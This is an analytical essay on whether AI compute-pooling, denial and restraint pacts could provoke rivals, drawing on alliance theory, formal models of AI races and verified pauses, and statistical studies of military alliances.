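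Benson and Smith's example of failure is Georgia. NATO's secretary general confirmed in April 2008 that Georgia would become a member, and the allies planned to return to the question in December. Russia invaded in August. Benson and Smith think the promise made membership look inevitable while leaving Russia months to prevent it. Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president at the time, later told Russian troops that Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia had not acted. His remark is some evidence of motive, but a leader justifying a war has reason to blame NATO, and the conflict over Georgia's breakaway regions was much older than the promise.

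Many scholars read China's shelling of Quemoy in September 1954 as partly an attempt to block the American treaty with Chiang Kai-shek, but the United States signed it anyway.

### From alliances to compute and models

Benson and Smith wrote about military alliances, so applying their argument to AI pacts is an inference. The equivalent of a German loan would be giving the rival chips or access to the members' models while their joint project is still unfinished. Chips would work particularly well because they compensate the rival now and also raise its chances later, so the pact shifts power by less. Fearon sees the same logic in classical diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was supposed to let others make compensating gains. The members of a denial pact cannot offer chips, because the purpose of their agreement is to withhold them.

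Members who hand over chips may worry that each concession will make the rival strong enough to demand another. Powell is fairly reassuring about this, at least for territory, because he finds that the two sides never fight when each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War can break out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it sharply. In his version of the model, if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift must be at least 11 percentage points to guarantee war. Members can sell chips in small lots, but a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are more like the pass, since whoever gets a copy has all of it.

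Partners could limit the pact's power by capping pooled compute, or by sharing access to a model without sharing the weights to build on. They could limit how quickly the pact gains power by adding computing capacity in stages over several years.

The two kinds of pooling also differ in speed. A joint data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide, so a rival has time to respond and a reason to do so early. Partners can copy model weights in hours, perhaps before anyone outside knows about the agreement, which corresponds to an *r* close to 1. A rival therefore has little chance to prevent the sharing and will probably respond afterwards. A government that announces a model-sharing agreement a year before sharing begins loses that advantage, and its position is closer to NATO's on Georgia. Keeping the agreement secret avoids this problem but gives up deterrence. Benson and Smith cite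 the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894, which its members kept quiet to avoid provoking Germany.

### Counter-alliances and emboldened members

A rival that expects to lose ground can also look for partners of its own. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described alliance formation among several great powers as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by allying whatever the others do, because allies make it safer than neighbours that have none and keep it from being isolated if the others ally. So every state allies, and two hostile blocs form, leaving all of them worse off than if none had allied.

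Snyder's strict assumptions are that no state is actually aggressive but none can be sure of that about the others, that the states are roughly equal in strength, and that wars develop too fast for anyone to find allies after the fighting starts. He thinks the last condition held from about 1870, and that the model captures the period up to 1939. He adds that an alliance against a plainly expansionist state is not self-defeating. The equality assumption fits AI badly, because most members of Pax Silica and of the World AI Cooperation Organization bring minerals, markets or diplomatic weight and are not contenders for the lead. The assumption about time fits better, at least for compute. A government can sign a declaration in a week, but if it waits until it has fallen behind to look for partners to share a data centre, it will be years late.

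A counter-alliance can also make conflict less likely. In the earlier example, the pact cut the rival's chances to 0.5 and the rival attacked. If the rival expects new partners to bring its chances back to 0.55, it will wait. The pact still provokes the rival into forming a second bloc, but that is better than an attack.

Support can also embolden the protected member of a pact, a problem known as moral hazard. Snyder argues that the usual remedy, a vague commitment, conflicts with deterrence because it gives a state more leverage over its ally but less over its adversary.

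Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, modelled alliances as insurance and found that moral hazard can help deter challengers. In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten one of two states, which have already agreed how much each will pay if the other has to fight. The payment makes a threatened state more willing to resist. The challenger knows about the treaty but does not know exactly what war would cost that state.

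Promised aid can make war more or less likely, depending on its size. Suppose the target would lose half of what it has by giving in, the challenger would win a war 40% of the time, and the target's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Without a treaty, the target resists only if its cost is below 0.1, which happens 20% of the time. Promised aid of 0.2 raises this to 60%, and aid of 0.3 raises it to 80%. If war costs the challenger 0.6, it loses 0.2 on average by fighting and gains 0.5 if the target gives in, so it will threaten the target as long as the chance of resistance is below about 71%. Aid of 0.2 therefore triples the risk of war, while aid of 0.3 ends it because the challenger no longer makes the threat.

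In that model, though, the protected state can only resist more, not act first. A member of an AI pact could feel safe enough to cut off the rival's minerals or break into its laboratories. The rival would then be responding to an attack, and the model does not show that more protection would reduce tensions in that case.

### How far this applies to AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's work to AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war as one state gets close to developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. (The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Levy's terms it would be preventive.) Whether AI pacts could create the same risk depends on how large and lasting a lead they could produce, whether a rival would notice in time, and what the rival could do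 short of war.

By the arithmetic above, a rival may act even if it doesn't expect the members to become unbeatable, but only if it expects the loss to last. If it can copy their methods or find chips elsewhere within months, its chances will recover and waiting looks better. A pact may also add less than its announcement suggests. When one member already has most of the compute, a long list of smaller partners won't change the rival's chances much. But a rival that expects AI to speed up AI research soon may count even a modest pact as a permanent loss, because a small lead would speed up the members' research and so keep growing.

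A rival is likely to notice a public pact in time to act. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro that contrasts a state's gradual growth with a decision to go nuclear. A pact is more like the decision to go nuclear, because it happens on a known date and the rival can consider what it would take to stop it. Uncertainty about the pact's effect doesn't necessarily make the rival wait. If the rival sees an even chance that the pact will achieve nothing and an even chance that it will cut the rival's chances from 0.6 to 0.45, the average is 0.525, which is low enough for the rival to act under the earlier figures. An announcement could therefore provoke a rival even if the members privately expect their working groups to produce little, which is a reason to word the press release carefully.

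Full-scale war between nuclear powers would very likely cost more than the 0.5 that rules out acting in the example. A rival that thinks almost all of AI's value lies in the future would accept a cost of up to 0.58 if *d* is 0.98, but that is unlikely to make nuclear war worthwhile. Limited action is more plausible. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can trigger a limited preventive strike, which against an AI project would probably mean sabotage.

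However, sabotage usually only delays a project, so it is worth much less than the conflict in Fearon's model. If the rival gets 0.5 a year before the pact takes effect and 0.4 afterwards, delaying the pact by one year gains it 0.1 for a year with a weight of 0.1, or 1% of the value of the whole prize. A three-year delay gains it less than 3%. That gain might justify a cheap, deniable cyberattack, but probably not an attack that invited retaliation.

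The rival could instead spend the same effort on getting stronger. If it can raise its later chances from 0.5 to 0.55 by stockpiling chips, starting a larger training run or signing partners of its own, it gains 4.5% of the prize without attacking anything. On these invented numbers, a rival to an AI pact is more likely to race than to sabotage, provided it is able to race. A denial pact that takes effect at once and closes every supplier removes this peaceful option and makes sabotage look better by comparison.

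## What models of AI races predict when some competitors cooperate

A rival that chooses to race against a pact still has to decide how fast to go and how much care to take. Economists and political scientists have modelled races in which competitors get ahead by neglecting safety and a failure hurts everyone. Few of these models include a pact, so working out what they imply about one usually means changing the inputs and seeing how the competitors respond. Because the inputs are invented or illustrative, the models can show why a rival might speed up or slow down, but not how much a real company or government would.

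### When two of three teams merge

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Emery, Park and Trager summarise and criticise it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the best performance wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its system works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. *Enmity* (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

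Suppose that no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, but every team knows that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and that *e* is 0.6. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its system is more dangerous if it does. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at a safety level of 0.9/(*n* × 0.6). Three teams would each choose 0.5 and two would each choose 0.75, so a merger that cut three teams to two would reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 25%. (The merger example applies the model's rules but is not in the original model.) Fewer teams are safer because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each of two equal teams wins more often than each of three.

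The merger's safety benefit can easily disappear. Safety in this example depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If the remaining competitor sees the merger as hostile, and enmity on both sides rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the two teams take exactly as little care as the three did.

A merger also tells outsiders something about who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result was that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Suppose that everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the laggard's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − 0.3. It prefers that to losing if *s* − 0.3 is more than 0.4*s*, which is true when *s* is above 0.5. So the leader can take no more care than 0.5 without tempting the laggard to undercut it. If the lead is only 0.1, the limit is about 0.17. Averaging over all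 possible leads, and assuming that the leader takes as much care as it can, gives these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Three teams** | 50% | 63% |
| **Two teams** | 25% | 52% |

The merger lowers the risk in both columns. But if the merger also reveals everyone's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 52%.

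Emery and colleagues trace the danger of competitors knowing where they stand to two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the team with the better performance always wins, however small its advantage. In their own two-player model, winning depends partly on luck, and a setting called *decisiveness* controls how much a small advantage counts. Competitors cut corners when they learn they are close and compete less when they learn they are far apart. When the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is dangerous. When luck plays a larger part, only very close competitors still cut corners, so public knowledge is often safer than leaving each competitor to guess where it stands.

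The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's system cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. This happens because losers tend to be competitors who fell behind and skimped on safety, and because each competitor relies on the others to be careful.

By this reasoning, members of a pooling pact would lower the risk by publishing their capabilities when they are far ahead, but in a decisive race they would raise it by publishing when the rival is close. They can hardly adopt a policy of publishing only when far ahead, though, because a rival that knew about the policy would infer from their silence that the race was close.

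### A laggard that gives up, waits or gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger known lead makes the race safer because the leader has room to take more care and a competitor that loses the race does no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) assumes that the trailing competitor can also do harm, and in that model a bigger lead can make the race more dangerous.

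In this model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in any period. It can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, though a state at the top level can win without risk. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* is less than 1.

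A simplified version of the model assumes that a laggard that waits is certain to lose. If the laggard uses the AI it has now, it has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If losing is 0.6 times as bad as a disaster, the expected harm to the laggard from gambling is 0.59 (0.11 for the disaster plus 80% of 0.6), so it gambles. If losing is 0.5 times as bad, the expected harm from gambling is 0.51, so it waits. If its chance of winning is only 1% and the risk of disaster is the same, it gambles only if losing is more than about 92% as bad as a disaster, so in practice it gives up.

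A pact that widens the lead can have opposite effects on two rivals. A distant laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology, so it stops trying once patient research looks hopeless too. A close laggard was waiting to use its technology because it hoped to catch up. Once the pact ends that hope, the laggard's best remaining choice is to use what it has immediately, since it might still win. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, using the weaker version of the technology carries an 11% risk of disaster for a state that has only just learned to build it and a 1% risk for a state one level higher. A laggard that catches up can therefore compete more safely, which may make the whole race safer.

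The leader may also take more risks when a trailing rival is gambling on safety, because winning quickly ends the danger that the rival will cause a disaster. To outsiders this would look like ordinary competition, even though the leader would be acting partly out of fear that its rival is careless.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that when the gap between great powers is dangerous, other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they warn against reading this too generally, and think that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to use the riskiest technology may work better. In their model, enmity is the only factor whose increase never lowers the risk of disaster. A pooling pact that modestly increased its leader's lead and made the rival more hostile would combine the two conditions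 in which a capable laggard gambles.

They also extended the model to three states. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology is fairly effective, the race is safest when all three are level. When either is low, it is safest with one leader and two laggards. In between, it can be safest with two leaders and one laggard. A pooling pact would create that position if the leader brought one partner up to its own level, but the extended model doesn't include partnerships, and all three states are still trying to beat one another.

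A pact to share safety methods can backfire for a different reason. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is low, a laggard does not use its technology if each attempt at the limit of its knowledge carries a risk of disaster between about 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states always use the most capable version they can. If developers shared safety research that cut the risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard would start using its most capable version and the total risk would rise. A large enough improvement would make up for this, so the danger comes mostly from small improvements that make a dangerous technology seem just safe enough to use.

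### Slowing down together

In the models so far, competitors choose how careful to be. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written soon after the heads of several American AI companies endorsed slowing down, instead models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from not at all to a top speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

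*Racing* means developing capability at top speed, and *pacing* means keeping capability level with the safety threshold. In one example, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. Each unit of capability a firm adds raises the logarithm of its profits by 2, and each unit its rival adds lowers it by 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, so the logarithm of each firm's profits grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If one firm paces while its rival races, the logarithm of its profits grows more slowly by 0.5 × 2 = 1 than if it also raced.

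Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing risk along a race into an equivalent constant rate, which these two numbers divide into three regions. Below 0.5, both firms get a higher payoff from racing than from pacing, and either can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff, so they cannot pace for long. Above 1, disaster is so likely that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races, so unrestrained racing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

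Fudenberg and Koh work through a one-sided slowdown in the middle region, at a risk of 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival, which races throughout. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 for every unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Pacing alone would bring a short period of safety but lose the leader its lead, so it races, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

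Their model doesn't include announcements, but its results suggest where a public restraint pact would matter most. In the middle region, firms need only a reason to expect restraint from each other, which a joint announcement could supply even without a penalty for breaking the pact. In the low region, each firm would gain by breaking its promise, so the pact would need a penalty or an enforcer. In the high region, firms can be expected to hold back even without a pact, though one might still help them do so in an orderly way.

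The pacing equilibrium also makes provocation harder to identify. In it, the firm that is behind develops as fast as it can until it catches up. The leader lets it catch up, and then both pace. So if two leading American companies agree to slow down and a Chinese company speeds up, the Chinese company may be provoked, or it may be doing what a cooperative laggard would do. Observers could tell which only after it caught up. If the leader starts far above the safety threshold, it will not wait for anyone, because reaching safety would take too long.

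In the model, firms can sustain pacing more easily when safety research progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher, or they are more patient. Faster safety research helps because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

### When firms can hide their progress

A company may use its best model internally for months before anyone else learns of it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that rivals see a new capability only when the firm releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks its promise then races in secret for the whole delay, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

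In the low-risk region pacing fails however short the delay is, and in the high-risk region it survives any delay. In the middle region it survives only up to a maximum delay. Applying the paper's formula to the numbers above, with a risk that jumps to 0.9 as soon as a firm passes the threshold, gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time, in which a cheat could build a lead of about 0.3. The maximum falls to about 0.2 if the risk is 0.7 and to zero if it is 0.5, so a restraint pact can tolerate less secrecy when the risk is lower.

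Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators follow their research. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals raises the risk. The results differ because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one decision and can't react to the others, so a close competitor can only use what it knows to decide how far to cut corners. In a race that goes on for years, firms can punish a rival that cheats, but only if they can see what it is doing.

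A public restraint pact can therefore fail because its members cannot verify each other's compliance. If two laboratories jointly state that they will pace their work, each knows what the other has promised. But if each can hide a year's progress, a cautious laboratory still has reason to race.

### How long a verified pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two countries could keep up a verified pause. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer.

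Both countries agree to stop advancing but continue safety research. At a review date, each chooses to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If only one advances and inspectors don't catch it in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If they do catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.

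Cheating is worth 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance that inspectors detect the cheat before it catches up with the frozen leader, so countries comply if that chance is at least 32%. At the start of the pause, a cheat needs 12 months to catch up, so inspections that would take about 31 months on average to find it are enough. Inspection at that intensity lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating.

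Countries keep adding compute during the pause, and in Gan's example the stock doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme could close it faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a 12-month pause, and in 5.7 months after a 24-month pause. Inspectors then have less time and must look harder. At month 24, the necessary inspection would cost each country 1.8, more than it gains from cooperation. The cost equals the gain when inspectors have 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, so on these figures that is the last review date at which the pact can hold.

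Two changes make the pact last longer in Gan's model. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperating becomes safer and hence more attractive, and the pact can hold until month 25.5. If instead monitoring costs half as much, the pact can hold until month 31.8. His game does not cover later months, when less of the 36-month pause remains than a country that cheated would need to catch up, so the pact does not necessarily become unstable after month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pact never starts.

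Gan says his inputs are illustrative. He chose the national payoffs and monitoring cost himself and took several figures on risk and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. We can therefore infer little from the model's dates about how long a real treaty would last. The dates also depend heavily on the inputs. If he uses the scenario's much higher risks instead of his own, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Early on, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart the race, so nobody would believe a threat to restart it. The threat becomes credible after some months of safety research.

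A pact is hardest to sustain between near-equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so the pact cannot begin at the basic monitoring cost. If two countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so a pact can hold only if a small lead is worth little. The pact can last until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

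The temptation to cheat can grow while the visible gap stays the same. This general point depends much less on Gan's numbers than the dates do, because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that more compute speeds up a secret programme. Here the pact works at first and becomes fragile with age, whereas in preventive action a rival moves before a pact takes effect. Outsiders who watch only the two countries' published capabilities would see no change. A cap on compute would address the problem directly, since the pact weakens in Gan's model only because the stock of compute grows.

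Gan also finds that the leader could wait longer if its follower progressed more slowly. Halving the rate at which ideas spread raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. A denial pact might therefore make a later restraint pact easier to police. But when Gan separately raises the leader's expected share of control in an open race from 50% to 55%, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The follower then has less to gain from cooperating but still as much to gain from successful cheating. Chip controls would plausibly have both effects, giving the leader more time to respond and the rival more reason to cheat. Gan calculates these effects separately, so the results cannot show which matters more.

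### Sharing technology with the rival

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact that gives the rival something to lose. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states gain knowledge about AI by funding research, and discoveries come by chance. Any discovery may produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, especially to a state that has them to itself, and research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

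Under the pact, the laggard gives up research towards transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the laggard keeps improving but the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win the race, the laggard gets a stream of technology without doing the research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

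In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the sharing pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it expects to win anyway. They call this the *Goldilocks effect*. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would never drop out on its own, but not so valuable that neither side would give up any of them. A higher penalty for losing the race can help sustain the pact. When Stafford and Trager cut that penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap because it had less to fear from a race.

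Under other assumptions, the laggard stops experimenting even when the gap is large. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops without the leader offering anything. If accidents do enough harm, the leader will go on sharing with even the most distant laggard, just to keep it from experimenting.

Paying the laggard in cash works for some inputs, but it can fail because the leader's lead grows while it pays, which weakens the laggard's threat to resume racing. Eventually the leader may have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not agree in the first place. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough that the leader still has a reason to satisfy it.

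The pact can survive some secrecy. Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret and found that it still has no reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. They also tried hiding the leader's discoveries from the laggard and having the leader hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. This works for some parameter values, but a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

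Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet plans concentrated on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, because the superpowers conceded civilian help to states close enough to worry them. They note that Swango denies the treaty was meant as such a bargain, and that some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The history supports the idea that potential laggards will demand technology in return for restraint, but it is weaker evidence that the technology kept them from building bombs.

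For AI, the example implies that a widening gap could destroy the basis for a sharing pact. If the United States were two steps ahead of China and moved three steps ahead by pooling compute with allies, then by Stafford and Trager's figures Washington would lose interest in sharing, and Beijing, left without an offer, would race. If China were only one step behind, the same pooling pact would make a deal possible. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress correspond to a "step", so we can't use the model to tell which case is closer to the truth. But a rival that protests about being left behind may be worried about losing its bargaining position as well as the race, if it is already close to the largest gap at which a deal is possible.

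### The competitor outside the pact

In all these models, a rival can race or hold back, but it cannot sabotage a data centre, cut off mineral exports or form its own group, as a real rival could. The models also keep enmity fixed, although exclusive pacts may well increase it. They represent each competitor as a single decision maker, whereas real pacts have to survive elections and changes of management.

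The most serious gap in these models is that none includes a pact between two competitors that leaves out a third. The models by Fudenberg and Koh, by Gan, and by Stafford and Trager have only two players, so any pact includes both. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe have a version with three racers, and Armstrong and colleagues have many teams, but neither model includes a pact. An outsider's response therefore has to be inferred, and the inferences differ.

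Under the rules of the merger example, a safety pact between two teams makes the outsider more careful too. Three teams with unknown capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5, then two of them make a binding public promise to raise theirs to 0.75. The outsider's best response is to raise its own to about 0.68. Its chance of winning rises from 33% to about 42%, so its own carelessness would hurt it more often, and losing to careful teams is less bad than losing to careless ones. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 28%. The outsider does slightly better than if it had joined the promise, so it would probably welcome the pact but stay out of it. The promise has to be binding because each member would gain by secretly cutting its safety level.

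Gan's figures are less encouraging. If the two members of a pause count as a single leader that has stopped, and the outsider as the follower, the outsider catches up after 12 months. The pause would have to end by then, however well the members verified each other's compliance. An outsider that had the leader's compute and was six months behind would catch up in only 4.4 months.

Gan simulates rules that bind only the leading country while the follower races on. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when its systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones. A restraint pact among one country's companies could have the same effect. Some other rules do better even with the follower racing. If the leader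 fixes research at 5% of its compute throughout and puts 25% into safety, the global probability falls to 41%. These figures assume that the follower stops being a danger once the leader reaches the most advanced stage. If the follower keeps racing after that, the probability is 86% even under the 5% research rule.

The two answers differ because the outsider has different choices. In the first, its capability is fixed and it can only decide how careful to be, so restraint by others lets it take less care. In the second, it is assumed to keep advancing, so restraint by others helps it catch up. A real outsider can choose both its speed and its care. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to this, since a firm that has caught up can either keep racing or join the others in pacing. In the model's middle region, the outcome depends on what the pact's members expect. If they think the outsider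 will never stop, their best response is to race too, and the pact collapses. If they think it will stop once it is level, they can wait for it to catch up.

Members could try to influence that choice with a clause that ends the pause if the outsider comes within a stated distance of them. An outsider that values the pause would then have a reason to stay farther behind, but if it could hide its progress, it would have a reason to come closer in secret. The clause would therefore work only if members could measure the outsider's capabilities, even though it had never agreed to inspections.

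## What the record of military alliances shows

The models leave open how an outsider will respond to a pact between its competitors. Military alliances are the closest case with enough examples to count. Like an outsider to an AI pact, an outsider to an alliance becomes weaker by comparison and has to decide how to respond. Between 1816 and 2000, states signed nearly 300 agreements that promised military help, and researchers have compiled lists of threats and attacks between states. Political scientists have studied this record for decades and still disagree about whether alliances deter attacks.

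### How the studies work

Most of the studies list every ordered pair of states in every year. Three states produce six entries a year, because each could start a dispute with either of the others. For each entry, the researcher records whether the first state started a *militarised dispute* with the second, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used military force. A statistical model then estimates how much the chance of a dispute changes when the second state has an ally, after allowing for factors such as distance, relative strength and whether both states are democracies.

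Data on alliances usually come from a project that Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues began, which classifies treaties by their text. Williams's online textbook chapter *Alliances and War* lists the project's five types of promise: to defend one another, to join an attack, to stay neutral, not to fight each other, and to consult in a crisis.

Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that alliances matter because potential attackers can infer from them who else is likely to join a fight. The inference depends on the type of pact. In her data for 1816 to 1944, defence pacts were associated with fewer disputes, while promises to join an attack or stay neutral were associated with more.

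When Benson extended the period to 2000, the already fairly small deterrent effect of defence pacts disappeared. The link between offensive pacts and conflict stopped being statistically significant when he removed only 215 of the 69,730 entries. More than a third of those removed were from 1939 to 1944.

### What the members promise

Benson thought the categories were too broad. The standard coding treats three quite different agreements as offensive. The Pact of Steel, which Germany and Italy signed in 1939, promised help in any war. In 1832 Britain and France agreed to embargo Dutch ships and use force if the Dutch did not withdraw their troops from Belgium. In 1856 Austria, Britain and France promised to protect the settlement of the Crimean War, by striking first if necessary. Benson re-sorted the treaties by whether they aimed to force a change or prevent one, and by what would trigger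 military help. (His book on alliances sorts the ones meant to deter slightly differently.)

| What members promise | Commitments, 1816–2000 | Yearly chance of a dispute, compared with having no alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Help in any war, whoever starts it | 33 | Members 249% more likely to start one |
| Force if the target refuses a stated demand | 19 | No clear change in members starting one |
| Help against a threat, even before an attack | 64 | Members 25% more likely to face one |
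| Help only if an outsider attacks | 139 | Members 18% less likely to face one |
| Help that members may decide to withhold | 64 | No clear change in members facing one |

The 18% reduction is small in absolute terms. In Benson's estimates, a state with no alliance has a 0.63% chance each year of facing a dispute started by a given other state, compared with 0.52% for a state with this kind of pact. That is about one fewer dispute for every 900 entries in the list. Being neighbours has a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by more than four.

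Weak states with strong allies gain the most from alliances. When a major power promises to help a minor power if someone attacks it, the minor power's chance of facing a violent dispute falls by 39%. But a major power whose major-power ally would support it in a pre-emptive strike, as well as in defense, is 174% more likely to face a violent dispute.

Benson gives two possible reasons why pacts that allow pre-emption are associated with more attacks. States may sign them as a last resort, when they already expect a war, or the adversary may fear that the members will strike first and so attack sooner. Britain's guarantee to Poland in August 1939 allowed pre-emption, and Germany invaded a week later. Few people would say that the guarantee provoked the invasion, but it counts towards the 25%.

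The pacts with a stated demand are the closest historical match for a chip embargo with published conditions for lifting it. They account for only 35 entries, because members dissolve them once the target complies, and none lasted more than six years. Benson notes that only one dispute began under them, but one in 35 is a higher rate than for states with no alliance. The sample is far too small to show whether such pacts are safe.

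### Do defence pacts prevent attacks?

In a 2011 study of data from 1816 to 2001, Jesse Johnson and Leeds concluded that states with defence pacts are less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others (*Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace*, 2011). If members don't become more aggressive, moral hazard cannot be much of a problem in the average pact.

Johnson and Leeds were stricter than most about which pacts they counted. As Williams explains, they left out secret pacts, since a promise can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. They also left out pacts that would not apply to the challenger. Huang (2025), in *Overlapping Alliances and the Risk of Interstate Conflict*, uses the Falkland Islands to show why this matters. Britain was a member of NATO when Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, but NATO's promise of mutual defence does not cover territory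 south of the Tropic of Cancer. A dataset that records only whether Britain had allies would count the invasion as a failure of deterrence.

Williams ran a deliberately simple test of this kind for 1816 to 2014. He recorded only whether each state had a defence pact with a state outside the pair, and found no significant link between having a pact and being either safer or more aggressive. He blames his measure, but also suspects that alliances deter in some circumstances and provoke in others, so the average hides both effects. Leeds and her co-authors found that deterrence also depends on the allies' military strength and foreign policy positions, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015).

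Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) challenged the deterrence finding with a different design in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* They divided history into ten-year windows, recorded whether a state formed an alliance in year five, and compared the frequency of conflict before and after that year. They were testing the steps-to-war theory, which holds that alliances make adversaries feel threatened and so lead to further hostile acts.

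According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, new alliances before 1945 were associated with more disputes and more wars, while those in the nuclear era were associated with fewer disputes but no fewer wars.

Leeds's data gave nearly the opposite pattern. Defence pacts deterred disputes up to 1944, but the effect vanished when Benson added the following decades. The two approaches therefore differ even on which period alliances worked in, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

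Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, reply that their finding survives many of the changes that Kenwick and colleagues made. They accept that one change alters the result, but argue that it is unsuitable for testing deterrence, though it may be appropriate for testing the steps-to-war theory. They also think the two theories are partly compatible.

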